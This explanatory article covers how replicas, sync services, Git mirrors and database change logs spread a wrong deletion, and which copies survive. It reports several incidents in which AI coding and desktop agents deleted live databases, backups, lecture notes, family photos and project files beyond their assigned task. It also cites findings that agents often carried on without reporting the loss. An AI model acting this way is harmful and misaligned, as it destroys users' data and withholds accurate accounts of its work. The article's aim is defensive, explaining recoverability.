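# How replication and automation spread an AI agent's destructive actions, and what contains them

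## Why does having several copies not protect data from a wrong command?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives running code, calling outside services and messaging other agents as typical actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a language model writes a request to use a tool, and a surrounding program (the harness) executes the request and returns the result. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the task ends. One of the tools is usually a shell, which can run any program on the machine. The agent works there with the privileges of the person who started it, so it can change nearly everything that person can, including documents, source code, database rows, rented cloud servers and disks,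 and the pipeline that installs new code on running systems.

Most of these systems keep several copies of their data because disks fail and buildings lose power. The copies protect very well against such accidents, but they do little against a wrong command that the system accepts as valid.

### Replicas, mirrors and backups

For example, an online shop might keep a table of 50,000 customers on one database server, the primary, and a replica of it on each of two other servers. Replication continuously copies changes from the primary to the replicas. Every night at 02:00, a scheduled job also writes a backup, a copy of the table as it stands at that moment, to separate storage.

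Microsoft's *What are redundancy, replication, and backup?* describes two ways to replicate data. In synchronous replication, the primary stores a change, sends it to the replica and waits for an acknowledgement before confirming the change to whoever made it. The replica therefore has every confirmed change, but each write takes longer, especially when the servers are far apart. In asynchronous replication, the primary confirms the change immediately and sends it to the replica afterwards, so the replica lags slightly behind. The lag is usually short. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* gives a typical lag for Aurora, an Amazon cloud database service, of under a second between regions and much less than 100 milliseconds within one.

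A mirror, such as a synchronised folder, stays identical to its source, so data deleted from the source is deleted from the mirror too. A backup does not follow later changes, and its data can be loaded back into the application. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company's reliability engineers protect data, uses this second property to distinguish backups from archives. Seven years of financial records kept for auditors are an archive, and taking a week to read them back may be acceptable, whereas a shop that has lost its customer table cannot wait that long.

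Suppose something empties the table at 15:00, a clerk notices at 15:20, and engineers have the 02:00 backup loaded and in service by 17:20. The detection time, from the destructive action until someone or something notices it, is 20 minutes. The recovery time, from then until the data is back in service, is two hours. The recovery point, the moment to which the shop can restore its data, is 02:00, so the shop loses thirteen hours of new customer records and address changes unless it can merge them back from another source. Organisations usually set a target for this in advance, called the recovery point objective. *RPO*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the point in time to which an organisation must recover its data after an outage.

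According to Microsoft, restoring from a backup typically takes hours and can lose hours of recent data, while switching to a standby replica commonly takes minutes. An owner may therefore come to think of the replicas as the better protection.

### A broken disk and a wrong command

At 15:00 the primary's disk fails, which destroys one copy and leaves the other two correct. The system promotes a replica to primary, and the shop is back online within minutes without anyone using the backup. Even with asynchronous replication, it loses only the last second or so of changes.

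Now suppose the disk is working, but an agent assigned to remove test accounts sends the statement `DELETE FROM customers` without the condition that would have limited it to those accounts. The database accepts the statement because its syntax is correct and the agent's login has permission to delete rows. Nothing in the database records what the agent was supposed to do. The primary deletes 50,000 rows and passes the change to both replicas, which delete them too. A second later, three healthy servers hold the same empty table. A monitoring program that compares the copies detects no problem, because it can only detect a copy that differs from the others.

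Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit account of a real command of this sort. The developer had connected the agent Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website. The agent ran a command in the database tool Prisma that needs a scratch database, which Prisma may wipe and rebuild, but gave it the live database's address instead. Prisma wiped the live database as designed, and no component malfunctioned. The reset hit all 22 tables, and two disappeared entirely because the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the layout did not include them. Most of the content was restored from backups and data that survived elsewhere.

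Software bugs spread through copies in the same way. In February 2011 a storage update at Google deleted several copies of the same mail, and 0.02% of Gmail users found their accounts empty. *Gmail back soon for everyone* (Treynor, 2011) explains that although Google kept copies in multiple data centres, a bug can, in rare cases, affect several copies at once. The mail survived on tapes, which the bug could not affect because they were offline. Restoring from tape took hours at best, whereas sending a user's requests to another data centre takes milliseconds. Three days passed before Google could report that Gmail was back to normal for the vast majority of the people affected.

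A shorter delay between primary and replica reduces the recent changes the shop can lose if the primary fails, with none lost at zero delay, but it also leaves less time to stop a wrong deletion from reaching the replica. The replica keeps the data only if the shop notices the mistake and disconnects the replica before the deletion arrives. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, no person can do that, and monitoring software would have to recognise the mistake almost as the command ran. Synchronous replication leaves no time at all, because the primary does not confirm the deletion until the replica has stored it.

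Adding copies does not protect against a wrong command either. Suppose each server has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its disk on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that three servers all lose their disks on the same day is one in a billion, and a fourth copy would make it a thousand times smaller. But the chance that a wrong command empties every copy is the chance that somebody sends one, however many copies the shop has.

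Copies also fail to protect data partly because they are exact, as an exception in Amazon's file storage service S3 suggests. AWS explains that when an owner uses S3 replication to back up data to a second region, a deletion by default adds a marker that hides the object only in the source. The copy in the second region stays visible, and is safer because it is less exact. An owner who runs both regions as live sites can have the markers copied as well, and a deletion in one region then hides the object in both.

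### Redundancy and recoverability

Google writes that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". Redundancy keeps a service working when one of its parts fails, while recoverability lets the owner bring back an earlier, correct state of the data. A team asked "Do you have a backup?" might answer that it has something even better, replication. Google calls this a classic but flawed answer, because a store that synchronises its replicas automatically is certain to copy a mistaken deletion to all of them, probably before engineers can isolate the problem.

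Exporting the database to ordinary files at intervals protects against user mistakes and faulty application code, but not against a fault in the file system if the exports sit on the same file system as the database. To survive a failure at a given layer, the data has to exist on different components at that layer, which is why Google had tapes. Copies further removed from the live system are less up to date, because they take longer to make. In Google's illustration, a transaction replicates in seconds, an export takes 40 minutes and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Restoring probably takes about as long as copying did. Replication is still useful, mainly because backups can fail too and ideally have replicas of their own, but Google advises against any recovery plan that relies on replication.

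Google classifies data loss by root cause, scope and rate. There are six root causes. The scope is either wide, affecting many users or records, or narrow. The rate is either sudden, as when a million rows shrink to ten within a minute, or creeping, as when ten rows disappear every minute for weeks. These combine into 24 types of failure. The table lists the six causes and uses the shop to show how much of the problem replicas leave uncovered.

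| Root cause | Example in the shop | Do the replicas keep good data? |
|---|---|---|
| User action | A customer deletes an account by mistake | No |
| Operator error | Someone runs a deletion without its condition | No |
| Application bug | A clean-up job selects the wrong accounts | No |
| Defect in infrastructure | A storage update destroys rows | Not if the defect affects every server |
| Faulty hardware | The primary's disk fails | Yes |
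| Site catastrophe | Fire destroys the data centre | Yes, if a replica stands elsewhere |

Each cause of data loss on Google's list comes in four versions, and a defence that suits one may be useless for another. Creeping loss is difficult for the shop because a clerk might notice nothing odd for much of the first day. At ten rows a minute, the table would take about three and a half days to empty. Google's list has no separate entry for AI agents, but their errors fit the existing ones. Replicas don't protect against an agent's operator errors, such as deleting rows from a live database, or the application bugs it introduces, such as a faulty clean-up job.

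Agents change the problem partly through their speed. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported a loss that took 9 seconds, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* takes its title from a developer's allegation. Agents also tend to hold broad permissions, which directly determine how much risk they bring, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). And they can act confidently on a wrong belief about where they are working, like the agent that mistook a live database for a disposable one.

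Destruction is still not the normal outcome. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 0.8% appeared irreversible and that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and saw only the context of each single call. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, attributes agent failures to model behaviour combined with credentials, tool access and delegated authority. On that view, how the copies are arranged matters as much as how good the model is.

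### Three conditions for a copy to survive

After a wrong command, a copy is of use only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It holds a state from before the error.
2. Someone or something notices the error before newer data overwrites that state or its retention period ends.
3. The credentials that caused the damage cannot delete it.

An ordinary replica fails the first condition within a second. The nightly backup meets it, but only for rows that existed at 02:00. In 2012, for example, a faulty deletion job at Google Music removed about 600,000 audio tracks. Google found 436,223 of them on tape, but the job had destroyed the other 161,000 or so before any backup reached them. Google replaced most of those from the music store's originals and had users' devices re-upload the rest. Sometimes no earlier copy exists anywhere. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents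 misusing files, and where the outcome was known, 23% of the harmful cases ended in total loss, for example of personal data without a backup.

The time the shop has to meet the second condition depends on how long it keeps each backup. Suppose it keeps them for seven days. The last good one was 13 hours old when the error happened at 15:00, so the shop has six days and 11 hours to notice. If each night's backup overwrites the one before, it has only 11 hours. After that, the backup job will have replaced the last good copy with a copy of the empty table. Gradual loss is harder to recover from, because the shop needs older backups and has to merge their contents with everything that changed since. In Google's experience, the hardest cases came to light only weeks or months after the bug's release. The shop also can't rely on the agent to report the loss. In 68% of the reports where Zhong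 and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

The third condition is easy to overlook because permissions don't matter in a hardware fault. In the shop, recovery depends on whether the agent's login, or another key it can reach, also opens the backup storage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested small models on databases that held a backup copy of the orders table beside the original. In 215 of the 392 trials that ended in a loss of protected rows, the backup copy was the only thing the agent destroyed. Much of that figure comes from one task, which told the agent to remove everything not on a list that omitted the copy, but an instruction to tidy up is not unusual. The study also describes three incidents from 2025 and 2026, at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, in which agents deleted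 live databases. In two of them, the agent's command also deleted the database's backups or automatic snapshots (read-only views of the data at one moment). In all three, the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach.

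## How do file sync services and repository mirrors spread a deletion?

A file sync service such as Dropbox or iCloud runs a program, called a client, on each of the user's computers to keep one folder the same on all of them. When the client finds that a file is gone, it often has to infer why, whereas a database replica receives a deletion as an explicit instruction from the primary.

### How a missing file becomes a deletion

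Suppose the owner of the shop keeps a price list in a synced folder on two laptops. The sync client on the first laptop finds the list in the cloud but not on its own disk. If someone deleted the file on this laptop, the client should delete it from the cloud. If someone just created it on the other laptop, the client should download it. The client can't tell which happened by comparing the cloud with the disk, and a wrong choice either destroys a new file or brings back a deleted one.

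The client therefore keeps a third list, a small database of the files that the laptop and the cloud both held when they were last in sync. If the price list is in this database, it used to be on the laptop, so the client treats its absence from the laptop as a deletion.

| In the record? | On the laptop? | In the cloud? | What the client does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes, unchanged | Deletes it from the cloud |
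| No | No | Yes | Downloads it as a new file |
| Yes | Yes, unchanged | No | Deletes it from the laptop |
| No | Yes | No | Uploads it as a new file |
| Yes | No | Yes, but changed since | Finds a conflict; a cautious client downloads the changed file |

The record has no column for who removed the file, or for the reason. If an agent on the first laptop deletes the price list by mistake, the deletion travels like this:

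1. The agent runs `rm prices.xlsx`. The file does not go to the Trash, which is only a folder to which the desktop's delete command moves things. `rm` removes it outright.
2. The operating system notifies the client that the folder has changed. The client finds the price list in its record but not on the disk.
3. The client sends the server a deletion marker for that file. The server adds the marker to the file's history as the newest entry and stops showing the file. The earlier contents stay in storage for the time being.
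4. The second laptop's client asks the server for everything that has changed since its last contact, and receives the marker.
5. That client checks that its own copy still matches its record. It does, so the client deletes the copy and updates the record.

When both laptops are online, the deletion usually spreads within seconds. If the second laptop is switched off, it keeps the price list until it next connects. An owner who knows about the mistake can start that laptop offline and copy the file somewhere else before reconnecting.

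People can set off the same chain without meaning to delete anything. In the Dropbox forum post *Need to restore a file inside a deleted a folder*, the user AAA007 had heard about a colleague's lost files and, to reduce the risk, moved a folder of critical files out of the synced folder and onto the laptop's own drive. A sync client treats a folder moved out this way as deleted, and the user later asked Dropbox how to restore a file from it.

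Clients guard against the simplest version of this error, in which the whole synced folder disappears because someone unplugged its disk. Syncthing, an open-source sync program, keeps a small marker inside each shared folder and stops syncing if the marker is missing. Some services, including OneDrive, also warn users after an unusually large deletion. The warning helps users notice the deletion sooner, but by then their other devices have probably applied it.

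### What the version history keeps

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that he came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted his entire autumn syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Claude apologised and blamed its own "carelessness", as quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered everything from Dropbox and published the story as a warning to others.

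Nobody has publicly said which Claude model this was or what program gave it access to the files, so the cause is still unclear. Cross considers a misread instruction, a bug in the file tools, and permissions broader than Baude intended as possible causes.

Dropbox can only have held old versions of files it was syncing, so the deletion almost certainly spread the same way as the price list's. Baude's client would have sent the deletion markers, Dropbox would have hidden the files, and any other computer of his that was online would have deleted its copies too. The history on Dropbox's server saved his files, because a deletion is recorded there as a new entry and the earlier versions are kept.

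The folders that a sync service keeps on the user's devices are mirrors, while its history on the server is a backup for as long as the service keeps it. In one respect this backup is better than the shop's nightly one, because it has a recovery point for each file at that file's last upload. A professor who edited his notes at 11:55 and lost them at 12:30 can recover the 11:55 version. The history also lets the user recover the earlier version of a file that an agent has overwritten with garbage, a change that the client spreads just as it spreads a deletion. But if an agent creates and deletes a file before the client has uploaded it, no version remains anywhere.

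Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, avoided a similar loss with iCloud. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, he had allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, to remove temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder of family photographs. The agent used terminal commands, so the files did not go to the Trash. iCloud had already synced the deletion, and Davidov had no backup in Time Machine, Apple's backup program. Apple's support staff pointed him to an iCloud Drive feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he restored tens of thousands of items.

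Baude noticed his loss over a lunch break, but other users take longer. The Dropbox user TobyBaz, in *Many files not in cloud after removing & deleting client*, cleared a work laptop on leaving a job and was asking about files missing from the cloud nine weeks later. Retention periods differ between services and plans, but a service with a 30-day history like Apple's would have dropped the files more than a month before that post. If an agent deletes a folder its owner opens once a year, that history can easily expire before the owner notices.

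Cross describes Dropbox's history as outside the agent's reach, which is true if the agent can only access files on the disk. But some agents can also use a web browser. If the browser is logged in to the user's account, the pages for restoring old versions are a few clicks from the pages for permanently deleting files. The program Baude used isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether it could have reached his version history.

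### A linked folder is not a copy

In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project was software for analysing historical stock-options data, and the agent had completed most of its tasks there successfully. According to Cross, the developer's instructions included the precaution "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

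*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. A developer asked the agent to refresh a mirror of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. That mirror contained 614 directory junctions, which look like ordinary folders but hold only the address of another folder. When a program opens a junction, Windows silently redirects the program to that other folder.

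Suppose the mirror has a folder `mirror\data` that is really a junction to `project\data`. The data files appear in the mirror, and programs can open and read them there. But the disk holds only one copy of each file, so deleting `mirror\data\prices.csv` deletes the project's `prices.csv`. To remove the mirror safely, a script has to check whether each folder is a junction before entering it, and if so delete the junction without deleting its contents. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script left the junctions in place and erased the files behind them.

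The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, or about 540 a second. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer attributes the other 48,218 to the live project. The deletion spread from the mirror to its source because parts of the mirror were the source itself.

The script also went through the project's history. Git, the version control system that most programmers use, stores every saved state of a project in a hidden folder called `.git`, usually inside the project folder itself. Antipov describes this local history as damaged, while SC Media UK says it was unrecoverable. The developer admitted to having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository, which would have kept everything up to the last upload.

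The agent told the developer to stop and read, and said that it had broken something, but the script had already finished. Most of the agents in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected were less candid. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that limits which files its commands can reach, but it does not work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

All of this comes from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted, according to TechRadar. Nobody has independently confirmed the number of files, but the mechanism is entirely believable and the figures in the log are at least consistent.

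A hard link, by contrast, gives one stored file two names, so deleting one name leaves the file available under the other. But if something damages the contents, both names lead to the damaged file. Git uses hard links to copy a repository quickly on the same disk. In the mailing-list discussion *propagating repo corruption across clone*, Git developer Jeff King (2013) ranks this method as very fast but with "no redundancy". A folder of hard links would therefore have survived the agent's script, but not a disk fault.

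### One-way mirrors and forced pushes

A sync client needs a record of the last state in which both sides matched, because changes can come from either side. A one-way mirror follows a simpler rule because it always treats the source as correct.

`rsync` is the standard tool for mirroring files on Linux. By default it copies new and changed files to the destination and leaves everything else there alone. With the option `--delete`, it also compares the files on both sides and removes any from the destination that the source lacks. It treats a file that disappeared from the source a minute ago the same as one that was never there. If the source is an empty folder because its disk failed to mount, `rsync --delete` empties the mirror. `rsync` skips deletions when it encounters read errors in the source, but reading an empty folder produces no error.

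Git has more protection than this by default. It stores each saved state, called a commit, under an identifier computed from its contents (a hash), and every commit points back to the one before it. A branch is a name that points to the newest commit in a chain. Suppose a branch on the server runs A, B, C, D, and a developer's out-of-date copy still ends at B. If the developer tries to upload, or push, that copy, the server rejects the push because it would drop C and D from the branch. A forced push (`git push --force`) turns that check off, and the branch on the server then points to B.

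A copy made with `git clone --mirror` skips Git's usual check against overwriting branch history. Each time it fetches, it overwrites its branches to match the source's, even if someone has forced a branch back to an earlier commit. With pruning enabled, it also removes the names of branches that the source no longer has.

### Jenkins, November 2013: 186 repositories rewound

Jenkins is an open-source program for building and testing software. In 2013 it had roughly 680 developers and more than 1,100 repositories on the hosting site GitHub, and nearly all of the developers could write to nearly all of the repositories. *Summary Report* (Kawaguchi, 2013), a postmortem by the creator of Jenkins, describes what followed.

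Early on 10 November, a developer started Gerrit, a code review server, on a personal machine and pointed it at a folder with copies of 186 Jenkins repositories. The copies were about two months old. Gerrit's replication plugin, which the developer had partly misconfigured, treated the local folder as the primary and the repositories on GitHub as its mirrors, and began updating them automatically. Git's default settings would have rejected nearly all of these pushes because the local branches were behind. But the plugin forced pushes by default, so it moved the branches in many of the GitHub repositories back to where they had been in September.

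All the commits were still on GitHub's servers, although two months of work appeared to be missing to anyone who opened one of these repositories. A forced push changes where a branch name points and does not overwrite any commit, because each commit is stored under its own hash. In the example above, C and D still exist after the branch has moved back to B, but no name leads to them. Git's housekeeping eventually removes such commits. A fresh clone doesn't include them either, because Git copies only the commits that names lead to.

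Several developers had noticed by 12:54 GMT, and within hours they knew the cause. To repair the damage, they had to find out which commit each branch in 186 repositories should point to. Where one person was clearly in charge and had an up-to-date copy, that person pushed it again, and most of the popular plugins were back within 24 hours. But many repositories had several maintainers, none of whom were sure who had pushed last. GitHub's support staff reset most of the remaining branches. The Jenkins developers wrote a script that worked out the right commits from GitHub's public log of events, and it found about a dozen branches that the support staff had missed. By the middle of the following week they had recovered every commit.

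Kawaguchi points out that most mistakes in Git are easy to reverse because Git keeps the old version, but it keeps no such history of branch movements. The closest thing is the server's reflog, which GitHub's users could not access. So the project decided to record every branch movement itself and to allow access controls on individual repositories. Kawaguchi also wanted GitHub to offer a switch that disables forced pushes, but warned that this would not be enough because people can also delete branches by accident. An agent with write access to a repository can force a push or delete a branch with a single command.

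### KDE, March 2013: damage at the source

The Jenkins commits survived because the plugin only moved branch names. KDE, a free software project best known for its Linux desktop, came closer to losing its code. It kept about 1,500 repositories on a main server, and mirrors called anongit handled some of the downloads and served as backups.

On 22 March 2013 the administrators shut down the machine that hosted KDE's main server to install security updates. When they restarted it, the server's file system was corrupt. The corruption may have begun weeks earlier, but nobody found out whether it had. The administrators turned to the anongit mirrors, but every one had severely corrupted repositories, and many or all repositories were missing. A Kubuntu forum thread, *The Great KDE Disaster of 2013*, quotes at length from *Too Perfect a Mirror*, a postmortem by Jeff Mitchell, one of the administrators.

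Further passages from the postmortem survive in a Hacker News discussion that the user mercurial (2013) opened under its title. In them, Mitchell traces the failure to a decision that the main server was "always to be considered the trusted, canonical source". The mirrors regularly fetched a list of current projects from that server and deleted any repository no longer on it. A KDE contributor in the discussion calls this reliance on the server's list the weak link. When the file system failed, the list was wrong, and the mirrors, working as designed, deleted good repositories that were missing from it.

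KDE had chosen this arrangement deliberately. In King's mailing-list thread, Mitchell explains that the administrators wanted deletions and forced updates to spread so that a branch removed because it contained personal information or a security problem would also disappear quickly from the mirrors. They felt safe partly because the main server did not let ordinary developers force a push without an administrator's help. That restriction guarded against careless developers but did not apply to the file system.

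It is less clear how the corrupted contents reached the mirrors. The administrators had assumed that Git would check the data whenever a mirror updated itself. King tested this by deliberately damaging a small repository and cloning it in several ways. A plain file copy passed the damage on unnoticed, while Git's own transfer method detected a damaged byte and stopped. He did find one gap. When a valid object sat in the place of another, a first clone finished without reporting failure, although a later update would have refused. He proposed a fix the next day. But KDE's mirrors used Git's own transfer method, so a damaged byte should not have got through. Mitchell (2013) later conceded in the same thread that his test of mirror mode had used the wrong option. He maintained that the mirrors had held corrupted repositories, but he could neither reproduce nor explain this.

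One machine kept its repositories, a new server that the administrators were preparing to move to. They had set up mirroring on it just one day before the failure. It synced every 20 minutes, and one sync happened to begin while the main server was rebooting. The request for the project list timed out, so the script skipped that step and deleted nothing. It then tried to update the repositories, but that also failed because the main server could not produce valid data. If the request had returned an incorrect project list, the script would have deleted every repository on the new server.

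On 23 March, the administrator Cooksley announced in *Downtime Notification* (2013) that the service was running again, with all repositories restored from another system. As far as the administrators knew, they had lost no commits, but Cooksley asked developers to push anything missing again. The anongit mirrors had to be rebuilt.

KDE had some other copies of its repositories. Every couple of days it packed each repository into an archive file for contributors with slow connections, but these archives lacked some of the repositories' metadata, and KDE sent them to the same anongit machines. Developers also had clones of whatever they were working on. Because a commit's hash depends on its contents, the administrators could have checked that a stranger's clone was genuine, provided they knew which hashes to expect.

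Commenters on Hacker News mainly disputed whether ordinary dated backups would have helped. KDE contributors argued that a backup of a corrupt repository is corrupt too, and that a week-old archive is almost worthless when developers can push their recent work again. Their critics answered that dated copies let the owner go back to before the damage, and one estimated that 30 full copies would take up only 900 GB. Both sides have a point, because some of KDE's repositories were corrupted and others were deleted. The signs of corruption went back to 22 February, a month before anyone noticed, so a week of unchecked backups might have contained no clean copy of an affected repository. But any copy from the day before would have been enough to restore the repositories that the mirrors deleted because of a bad list.

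In September 2012, a file system fault corrupted one of the anongit mirrors, and a user got a Git error when trying to clone from it. KDE (2012) replied that the main copy was unaffected and took the mirror out of service. One-way mirroring keeps faults in a mirror from reaching the source, but damage at the source can still spread to the mirror.

The postmortem worried the developers of the PostgreSQL database, who had recently had a bad forced push of their own. In the thread *Interesting post-mortem on a near disaster with git* (Lane, 2013), they considered keeping clones that are deliberately a day or two behind. Magnus Hagander added that they had caught the bad push because the project's public copy did not use mirror mode. An ordinary clone that accepts only new commits on top of old ones stops with an error when a branch moves backwards. KDE had once used ordinary clones too, but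 gave them up because legitimate forced pushes kept blocking the updates.

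## How does a destructive statement travel through a replicated database?

Suppose the shop's three servers run Postgres, a widely used open-source database, and an agent again sends `DELETE FROM customers` to the primary. The two replicas receive the primary's write-ahead log instead of the statement itself. The primary writes this ordered record of changes before anything else, and the replicas repeat the changes listed in it.

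### A DELETE without a condition

Postgres stores a table in pages of 8 kilobytes, each with room for dozens of customers. PostgresAI, a company that sells tools for running Postgres, explains that the primary first changes a page in memory and writes a log record of the change. The transaction commits once that record is safely on disk, and the changed page follows later. The replica receives only the log and rebuilds the same pages from it. For the agent's statement, this means:

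1. The primary accepts the statement and goes through the table row by row.
2. It marks each row as deleted by this transaction but leaves the contents on the page. For each of the 50,000 rows it adds a short log record with the page and the row's position.
3. It sends the log to the replicas while the statement is still running, so they may already be marking rows. Queries on all three servers still return every customer, because the transaction has not committed.
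4. The primary writes a commit record, and the rows disappear from its query results. The agent could have cancelled everything up to this point, but most clients commit each statement automatically.
5. The replicas replay the commit record, and the rows disappear there too.

Within one data centre, replication usually takes less than a second. Replicas fall further behind when the network fails. In October 2018 a network fault cut off GitHub's East Coast data centre, and GitHub's failover software made West Coast servers the new primaries. Several seconds of writes had not reached them, according to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018). A wrong deletion among those writes would also have stayed on the East Coast, but only because of when the fault happened to occur.

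Rows marked as deleted stay on the pages until the autovacuum process frees the space. By default, autovacuum checks for work about once a minute. The replicas repeat its clean-up because those changes are also recorded in the log. An engineer who turns autovacuum off immediately can sometimes read the deleted rows with an add-on such as pg_dirtyread, but after about a minute the rows are probably gone.

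Stopping a destructive statement is easier before it runs. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a check in Prisma 8 that rejects a `DELETE` without a condition. The check covers only queries that pass through Prisma. Madden, writing for the company that makes Prisma, concedes that no tool can stop a process with the database's credentials from opening its own connection.

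### DROP TABLE and TRUNCATE

`DROP TABLE customers` removes the whole table. The primary deletes the table's entries from its catalog (the internal tables that list everything in the database) and writes a commit record listing the files to delete. It then deletes those files, and each replica deletes its own copies when it replays the record. The log grows by a few kilobytes regardless of the table's size. `TRUNCATE` keeps the table but replaces its file with an empty one. Neither command leaves rows that are marked as deleted but that an engineer could still read.

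A replica can take longer to apply a drop when the table is very large. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) notes that a drop finishes in milliseconds on a 128-row test copy, but dropping a 5.1-tebibyte table can stall replay on the replica. A long query on the replica can also delay the drop, by default for up to 30 seconds, after which Postgres cancels the query. These delays only postpone the drop, because it is already in the replica's copy of the log.

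### What different kinds of replication carry

Postgres copies changes to pages here, which is called physical replication. MySQL, another open-source database, keeps a separate log for its replicas and can write it in two ways. In row-based replication, the default in current versions, the log lists each row that changed. In statement-based replication, the log contains the text of the SQL statement, and every replica reruns it.

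| Method | What it carries for the DELETE | What it carries for the DROP | Can the log give the rows back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Page and position of each deleted row | Catalog changes and a list of files | Not reliably |
| Row-based | By default, the full contents of each deleted row | The statement's text | Yes after a DELETE, no after a DROP |
| Statement-based | The statement's text | The statement's text | No |

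A row-based log can therefore also be used to repair data, though it wasn't designed for that. MariaDB, a close relative of MySQL, has a tool that reads such a log backwards and turns each deletion into an insertion. The tool cannot restore a dropped or truncated table, because the log doesn't record the rows that were removed.

Statement-based replication can also make the copies differ. If an agent runs `DELETE FROM customers LIMIT 100` without specifying an order, each server may delete a different hundred rows. Some customers then remain on one server but not another, and an engineer has to work out which copy is right for each customer.

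MySQL replicas normally start on a transaction only after the primary has committed it. A deletion that took the primary ten minutes may take a replica about as long, and an engineer who stops the replica in that time can save the rows. Postgres also offers row-based copying, called logical replication. At least up to version 18, it does not copy changes to the database's structure, so a table dropped on the source stays on the subscriber with all its rows. It does copy a `DELETE` and, by default, a `TRUNCATE`.

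### Synchronous replicas and failover

A synchronous primary waits for a replica to acknowledge the deletion before it reports success, so at least one replica has the deletion by the time the agent reads "DELETE 50000". In Postgres's usual setting, the replica has stored the commit record but may not have replayed it, so a query there might still return the deleted customers for a moment. Cancelling the command during the wait does not undo the deletion, because the primary has already committed it on its own disk.

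Failing over to a lagging replica may not recover the deleted rows. According to the database blog boringSQL, a promoted Postgres replica has to finish replaying the log it has received before it can accept writes. If that log includes the deletion, promoting the replica deletes the rows there too.

In some newer cloud databases, a replacement server uses the same storage as the server it replaces, so there is no second set of pages to switch to. In Google's AlloyDB, the replacement attaches to that storage and continues where the old server stopped. ClickHouse describes a similar design in Neon, another Postgres-based service. This makes recovery from a failed server very fast, but the emptied table is still empty on the replacement.

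Failover does help when someone deletes the database's files instead of its rows. If an agent with a shell on the primary runs `rm -rf` on Postgres's data folder, the operating system removes the files without going through the database. Postgres therefore writes no log record, and the replicas have nothing to replay. They keep all 50,000 customers, just as they would after a disk failure. In GitLab's 2017 outage, an engineer deleted the live database this way, but the only replica was already out of action. Pittman (2018) uses the outage as a teaching case in *Reliable Software Systems*.

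This protection depends on the replicas copying the database's log. If the copying happens at the disk level instead, as with two mirrored drives in one server, deleting a file is an ordinary write, so both drives lose it.

### Cascades and change feeds

Every row in the shop's orders table has a customer number, and a rule called a foreign key requires that customer to exist. By default the database refuses to delete a customer who has orders, so the agent's `DELETE` would fail and change nothing. Many developers choose `ON DELETE CASCADE` instead, which deletes the orders along with the customer. If the agent deletes 50,000 customers who have 200,000 orders with three lines each, and deletes cascade from customers to orders and from orders to lines, that one statement removes 850,000 rows.

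When deleting customers also deletes their orders through a cascade, Postgres records all of the deletions in its log. In older versions of MySQL, the storage engine carries out the cascade itself, and the log lists only the deleted customers. The replicas still lose the orders because their own storage engines repeat the cascade, but an engineer who reverses the log recovers only the customers.

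A foreign key also blocks `DROP TABLE customers`, but Postgres's error message includes a hint to add `CASCADE`. Madden argues that such hints are dangerous with agents, which try to get the command to succeed and often follow them. Here, `CASCADE` would remove the foreign key and leave the orders with customer numbers that no longer match any customer record.

The shop probably also copies its data into systems outside the database, such as a search index for staff, a cache that keeps frequently used records in memory and a data warehouse for sales analysis. A program keeps these copies current through a change feed. It reads the database's log and sends out a message for each changed row, typically within seconds. The agent's `DELETE` therefore produces 50,000 messages, each an instruction to remove one customer from the receiving systems.

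| System | After the DELETE | Use for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | The feed removes every entry | Only if the feed had stopped; holds searchable fields only |
| Cache | Entries vanish at once or when they expire | A few recently used records, for minutes or hours |
| Warehouse that adds each change as a new row | Marks customers as deleted and keeps earlier versions | Often good, if it copies every column |
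| Warehouse reloaded each night | Keeps yesterday's table until the next load | Good until that load, which the shop must stop |
| Stored feed messages | Earlier messages stay until their retention ends | Good for rows that changed recently |

A `DROP` or `TRUNCATE` often leaves more data behind in systems updated through a change feed than a `DELETE` does, because it produces no message for each row. Debezium, a common open-source program for change feeds, skips truncations by default. A search index may therefore still list customers who are no longer in the database. Such stale entries are normally a fault, but after a mistaken deletion they preserve some of the lost data.

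These leftovers can be newer than the backup. InCommon runs a service through which American universities accept each other's logins. In June 2018, a configuration error during a routine upgrade deleted all data from its management application's production database. InCommon (2018) reports that staff partially restored the database that evening from the previous day's backup and identified 13 entities whose changes InCommon had published before the upgrade. Publishing continued without interruption, and full restoration came the next day, 19 hours and 15 minutes after the outage began.

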